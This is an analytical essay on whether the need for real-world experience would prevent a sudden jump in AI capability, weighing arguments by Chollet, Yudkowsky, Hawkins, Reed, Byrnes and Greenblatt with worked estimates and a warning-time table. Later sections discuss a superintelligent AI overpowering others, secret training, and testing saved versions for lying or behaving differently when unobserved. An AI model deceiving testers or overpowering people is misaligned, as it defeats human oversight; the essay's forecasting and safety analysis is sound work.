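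Simulators need real data as well. A world model learns from records of what happened, and it can't discover anything that its records don't show. EfficientZero V2, for example, couldn't practise for rewards it had never found. Gathering the data may not take long for kitchens and roads, because people have already recorded a great deal about them, but it would take longer for a new material or a disease that doctors don't yet understand. In those cases somebody has to run the experiment, and the AI has to wait for the result.

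Some consequences take time to arrive, however many copies of the learner there are. Ten copies can plant ten gardens in the same spring, but none of them gets a harvest before the summer. If learning to run a business takes three attempts of three months each, and each attempt builds on the last, the learner needs nine months. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that physical experience divides evenly among copies. It therefore gives only a minimum training time. The true time also can't be shorter than the longest series of real events in which each has to wait for the one before.

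For much of an education, that series may be quite short. A child can read in an afternoon about what happens to a neglected garden, and adults learned from reading most of what they know about slow events, such as the growth of trees or the failure of companies. An AI needs to watch a slow event in real time only if it has to see something that books leave out.

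## Would a real-time limit rule out a sudden jump in capability?

If an AI had to live through a lot of slow events to learn what it needs, its developers would take years to train it. Some writers conclude that AI can't make a sudden jump, which means going from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks or months, too fast for society to adjust. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can't become competent at something without experience of it.
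2. For most skills that matter, that experience has to come from the real world.
3. The real world provides experience at its own pace, however fast the computer runs.
4. Therefore an AI will take years to become competent at most skills that matter.
5. Therefore no AI can go from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks or months.

Even if the premises are true, the last step doesn't follow, because an AI that took ten years to train could still surprise everyone who hadn't been watching. The argument works only if outsiders also see the AI improve during training.

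### A human brain in an octopus

AI researcher François Chollet gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2017 essay. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

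Chollet holds that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, upbringing and environment. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he points out that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. He argues that improving the brain alone is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory, because "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". He therefore expects civilisation as a whole to produce better AI over a long period, much as it has produced better science.

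Yudkowsky agrees that a learner needs some experience, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot. An AI might take three days or three decades to learn to control an octopus's body, and Chollet's argument is consistent with either.

He illustrates the point with a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

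(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule starts with an estimate of one half and adjusts it to fit the coin. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate after 200 flips will typically be within about 3 percentage points of that, since √(0.73 × 0.27 / 200) ≈ 0.03. Someone who knew the bias from the start would predict later flips only slightly better. So a learner with very general assumptions can adjust to a particular world with fairly little data.

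The rule shows that a good learner may not need much experience, which undermines Chollet's claim about the environment. But it doesn't determine how quickly that experience will arrive, since 200 coin flips take a few minutes and 200 harvests take 200 years.

Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any person. Human masters depend on centuries of recorded games and on strong opponents, and no one could reinvent all of that alone. AlphaGo Zero did, so a single system can sometimes outdo what a civilisation has accumulated. But the computer could supply all the experience itself because the rules of Go fit in a short program, and nobody has written down the rules of running a hospital.

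Yudkowsky does allow for bottlenecks. He imagines making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster while they keep the same computers, and guesses that research might speed up by a factor of only 50. That implies that about 2% of the work consists of waiting for something that faster thinking can't hurry:

1 / (0.019 + 0.981/1,000) ≈ 50

A bottleneck of this size wouldn't prevent a sudden jump, because 50 years of research would still take only one year. In a field where researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, the same calculation gives only a twofold speed-up, so a real-time limit could hold back medicine but barely affect mathematics.

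### Houses and observatories

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins reaches a conclusion like Chollet's from a theory of the brain. According to a reader's notes on his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins doubts that AI will improve explosively because a machine that can learn a model of the world still has to learn it. Some of that learning requires watching natural processes or building experiments and observatories, which takes time.

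In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, Hawkins says the brain's outer layer runs the same circuit throughout, in about 150,000 columns that each learn models of things through movement. To learn the layout of a new house, for example, you have to walk from room to room, open the doors and look around.

In the same interview he accepts that people can learn from books, and says that a machine's body could be virtual. If so, much of what an AI has to learn doesn't require the real world. The house is also a poor example of a real-time limit, since ten robots could explore ten rooms at once and share what they found.

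The observatory is a better example. An AI cannot learn from reading or simulation what nobody has yet observed. This limits the discovery of new facts about nature, but an AI could become superhuman without discovering any. An AI that had mastered everything in the world's libraries, and could combine it better than any specialist, would already surpass people in many fields.

Hawkins also doubts that a machine could beat people at everything, because people can do so many things. The reader objects in their notes that an AI that learns much faster than people would count as superhuman even if it never learned to do most of them. Byrnes agrees. He defines superintelligence as the ability to work out unfamiliar things quickly, which an AI could have before it had learned any particular trade.

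Byrnes and Hawkins both think that a fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex produces most of human intelligence, and that people could copy it. They disagree about whether AI capability could jump suddenly, mainly because Byrnes thinks an AI could get nearly all the experience it needs from recordings and virtual worlds.

### No practice, no skill

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, tries to rule out these escapes. He argues that if a company's AI systems did all its AI research inside a data centre, they could not make themselves generally superintelligent without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would keep improving on its own tests without getting better at much else.

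He starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, where an engineer may spend a week on a task that corrects one observed failure. If AI systems gain skills one at a time like this, nothing suggests that mastering AI research would also give them the other skills.

Reed then argues that companies have almost nothing for their models to practise on. The internet has plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Programming is the exception, because the code itself is online. A model can write good advice about the card game *Dominion* and still play it badly. He says better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still can't learn from none.

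He objects to simulation for two reasons. First, the AI systems couldn't tell whether they were improving at something they didn't yet understand, because they would have only their own tests to go by. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular programming test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. The price customers will pay for a new product depends on preferences nobody can look up, so a simulator would have to guess them.

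He compares this with his own experience playing *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks alone planning his strategy, and the plan is usually worthless within minutes of the start.

If the data don't exist yet, sample efficiency may be useless at first, but it matters a great deal once the AI can gather them. A new employee has no data about the company, but she gathers them in her first few months, and if she learns quickly she soon becomes useful. An AI with the same ability could leave the data centre ignorant of most jobs and learn them at least as fast. Reed's opponents at *Twilight Imperium* can't predict the game either, so an AI would only have to adapt better than they do to win.

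Reed anticipates this reply. He doubts that researchers in a data centre could design such a learner, because they would lack the varied set of real problems that evolution had to test it on. But evolution's problems didn't include programming, surgery or rocket design, and humans learned to do all three. A limited set of test problems was evidently enough to produce a very general learner once, though evolution took an enormous amount of time.

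Recent results also count against the claim that a model has to practise a problem to get good at it. When Reed published his essay in May 2026, the best model had recently scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games without instructions. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on games that weren't public. But those games have clear rules and give immediate results, so they are much easier to learn from than a market or a negotiation, where Reed's argument is still fairly strong.

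### From irrelevant to superhuman in two years or less

Byrnes makes the opposite forecast in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in almost no time. On the low estimate, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within the same week. He estimates that the research needed in between would take 0 to 30 person-years (30 would be 15 people working for two years). By his account, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress.

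Byrnes expects the stretch to be short because few people will care about a brain-like AI until it can do something that language models can't. By then, he argues, it will already need to use language, reason and do useful intellectual work, and he can't think of an obstacle that would allow all that but stop it from going further. He expects the remaining improvements, such as adding neurons and running faster, to be easy.

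Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that somebody will have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before anybody has an efficient one. The inefficient version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, but people with large data centres would run it anyway. He expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

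Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with language models, or to train it partly by imitating people. Either would make early versions useful sooner, so the change would look more like a continuation of existing trends. He notes that chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of champions.

Byrnes replied that imitation would probably interfere with learning. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. She would learn less if her brain made her repeat his words instead. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were quite good but which a different method soon overtook. Greenblatt answered that, on this comparison, language models would take over a large share of human work before the new method arrived. That is a fair point, and it makes Byrnes's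 picture of a small team surprising an ordinary world harder to believe.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued that evolution works in small steps, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 of them, researchers might find them one by one and build gradually better systems. Someone else replied that inventors also improved the steam engine step by step, but a person copying a finished engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Which case applies depends on whether researchers invent the algorithm or copy it from the brain.

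Greenblatt's figures for Go show what the disagreement depends on. One version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. He warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. Around the level of top human experts, he expects ten times the computation to buy about 1.2 standard deviations of skill, measured by how much people differ from one another. At that rate, getting three standard deviations beyond the best person would take

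10^(3/1.2) ≈ 316 times as much computation

If the first human-level system trained on ten chips, as Byrnes thinks possible, developers would need about 3,000 chips, which large companies could gather within a day. But if it trained on 100,000 chips, they would need more than 30 million, which would take years to collect. So Greenblatt's estimate implies a gradual change only if Byrnes is wrong about how little computation brain-like AI needs.

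Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated a similar question in 2021. On the gradual view associated with Christiano, weaker systems transform the economy first, and world output doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Growth that fast would be an obvious warning, but Byrnes doesn't expect one.

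### A late jump is still a jump

If the real world limits how fast an AI can learn, a sudden jump in capability would come later, but it wouldn't necessarily be smaller or easier to predict.

Every human doctor needs ten years of medical training, but an AI needs to be trained only once because it can be copied. If the trained system has as many connections as the brain, about 100 trillion, and each takes one byte to store, the file is 100 terabytes and takes about 22 hours to copy at 10 gigabits a second. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. The real-time limit would therefore apply to training the first AI doctor, but its copies could start work the following week.

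People see children develop because children grow up in homes and schools. An AI might learn in a locked building where few people could observe it, so how gradual its progress looks depends more on where it learns than on how long it takes.

Whether a real-time limit would rule out a sudden jump depends on the reason for the limit. If Reed is right, an AI can learn most jobs only by doing them for customers, who would notice it improving. Progress would also be visible if, as Chollet expects, it is spread across a whole civilisation. But an AI that mainly had to wait for the experiments and observatories Hawkins describes could do so in private. Reed says that learning jobs could also happen out of sight if AI companies recreated parts of the economy themselves, though he expects that to take a lot of time and money.

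A long training run would be harder to keep secret than a short one. If an AI needed thousands of hours with real people and objects, staff would have to talk to it and repair its robots, and over several years some of them would change jobs and take what they knew with them. But a few hundred people could know about the project without society preparing for it.

### What the developers would learn

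Developers can save copies of an AI as it trains, so they would have versions with the experience of a six-year-old, a ten-year-old and a teenager. They could test whether each version lies, how it behaves when it thinks nobody is looking, and whether a fix that worked at ten still works at fifteen.

Developers don't need slow training to study a partly trained model, because a saved copy doesn't change. In a two-week run, they could stop on the seventh day and study that version for a year. A long run would, however, give them time that competition can't take away. Byrnes thinks a developer could choose to go slowly only if it were well ahead of everyone else and had kept its algorithm secret, and that it would gain months at best. If training had to take ten years, a rival that started a year late would finish a year late, unless it stole the model and skipped the training.

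Intermediate versions may also be less informative for brain-like AI than for language models. Companies mostly freeze a language model before releasing it, so people use the same model that was tested. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. The results of a safety test would then become less reliable as the AI kept learning.

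The public would learn about these versions only if the developers released them or published results. Byrnes doubts that they would release anything. If training is cheap, they won't need income from an early product, and their engineers could make the system much better instead of preparing a release. Developers might also hold back because they were worried about safety.

### Weeks, a year or ten years

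The table shows roughly how much warning different training times would give, assuming a brain-like AI needs 20 years' worth of human experience to become superhuman and gains it at a steady pace. The warning is the time between the AI first impressing people who know about it and becoming superhuman. Byrnes thinks this could be a very small part of the run. AlphaGo Zero's climb from the level of the thousandth-best player to beyond the best took about 60% of the time it needed to become superhuman. The table uses 10% and 60%.

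| Training time | Experience gained | Warning, if 10% of training | Warning, if 60% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.4 years a day | 1.4 days | 8 days |
| One year | 1.7 years a month | 5 weeks | 7 months |
| Ten years | 2 years a year | 1 year | 6 years |

These are the developers' warning times. The public gets the same warning only if the developers announce what they have as soon as it impresses them. If they say nothing until training ends, the public's warning time is zero in every row.

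If training took two weeks, the AI would gain about three or four years of experience between Friday evening and Monday. Developers would have to pause training to learn much from any version. Even if they announced everything immediately, governments would have only about a week to respond. The jump would be sudden however open the developers were, although outsiders might have spent the previous year or two reading papers about the system's unimpressive predecessors.

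If a real-time limit stretched training from two weeks to a year, developers would have time to run serious tests, call in outside experts, and start again if the results were bad. People outside the company would benefit much less. Seven months is too short to retrain a workforce, and a jump that takes seven months still counts as sudden, since a sudden jump is defined as one that takes weeks or months.

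Ten years of training would rule out a sudden jump if the developers were open about it. The public could see the AI when it had the abilities of a child and have between one and six years to prepare before it had those of an adult. If the developers kept the training secret, the public would see the same sudden jump as in the two-week case, but ten years later.

A ten-year training run also might not give ten years of warning, because its developers would have strong reasons to look for shortcuts. If in the fourth year somebody built a much better simulator, or found a way to merge what many copies had learned, the remaining six years of training might take six weeks. People who had planned around a ten-year schedule could then be less prepared than people who had never believed in one.

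Byrnes doubts that even years of gradual progress would be enough. He imagines companies using AIs of modest intelligence for five years before a superintelligent one arrives, and thinks it could still outbid or overpower all of them. In his view, splitting the change into three or five stages wouldn't help, because at least one stage would be large enough to give the newest AI an enormous advantage. But people could use the five years to secure their computer systems and pass laws, and the AIs already in use could help them. It's unclear how much that would reduce the advantage, and Byrnes doesn't estimate it.

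### Starting from a language model

All three cases assume that the AI starts from nothing, as a baby does. Developers would have good reason to start from a language model instead, since it is already trained on most of the text it would need. The AI would then need only the experience that text leaves out, so its training would be shorter and a real-time limit would delay it less.

The change would probably also be more gradual, for the reason Greenblatt gives. Each version would improve on a product people already pay for, so developers would earn money by releasing it, and the public would see most of the steps. Byrnes doubts that language models will find a better algorithm by themselves. If they do, people will at least have seen AI do major research first.

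An abrupt change could still happen if a developer found a way for models to keep the skills they pick up from a prompt and to merge what different copies had learned. A million copies working around the clock would gather about 2,700 years of experience a day. They would be doing real jobs for customers, so they would be collecting the data that Reed says the companies lack. Everyone could watch this happen, but it might still be too fast for society to adjust.

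The limit would then apply only to lessons that have to come one after another. The copies could learn much the same from answering a million customers' complaints at once as from answering them in turn, so they might master that task within days. Learning to run a business might still take them months, because each attempt builds on the last.
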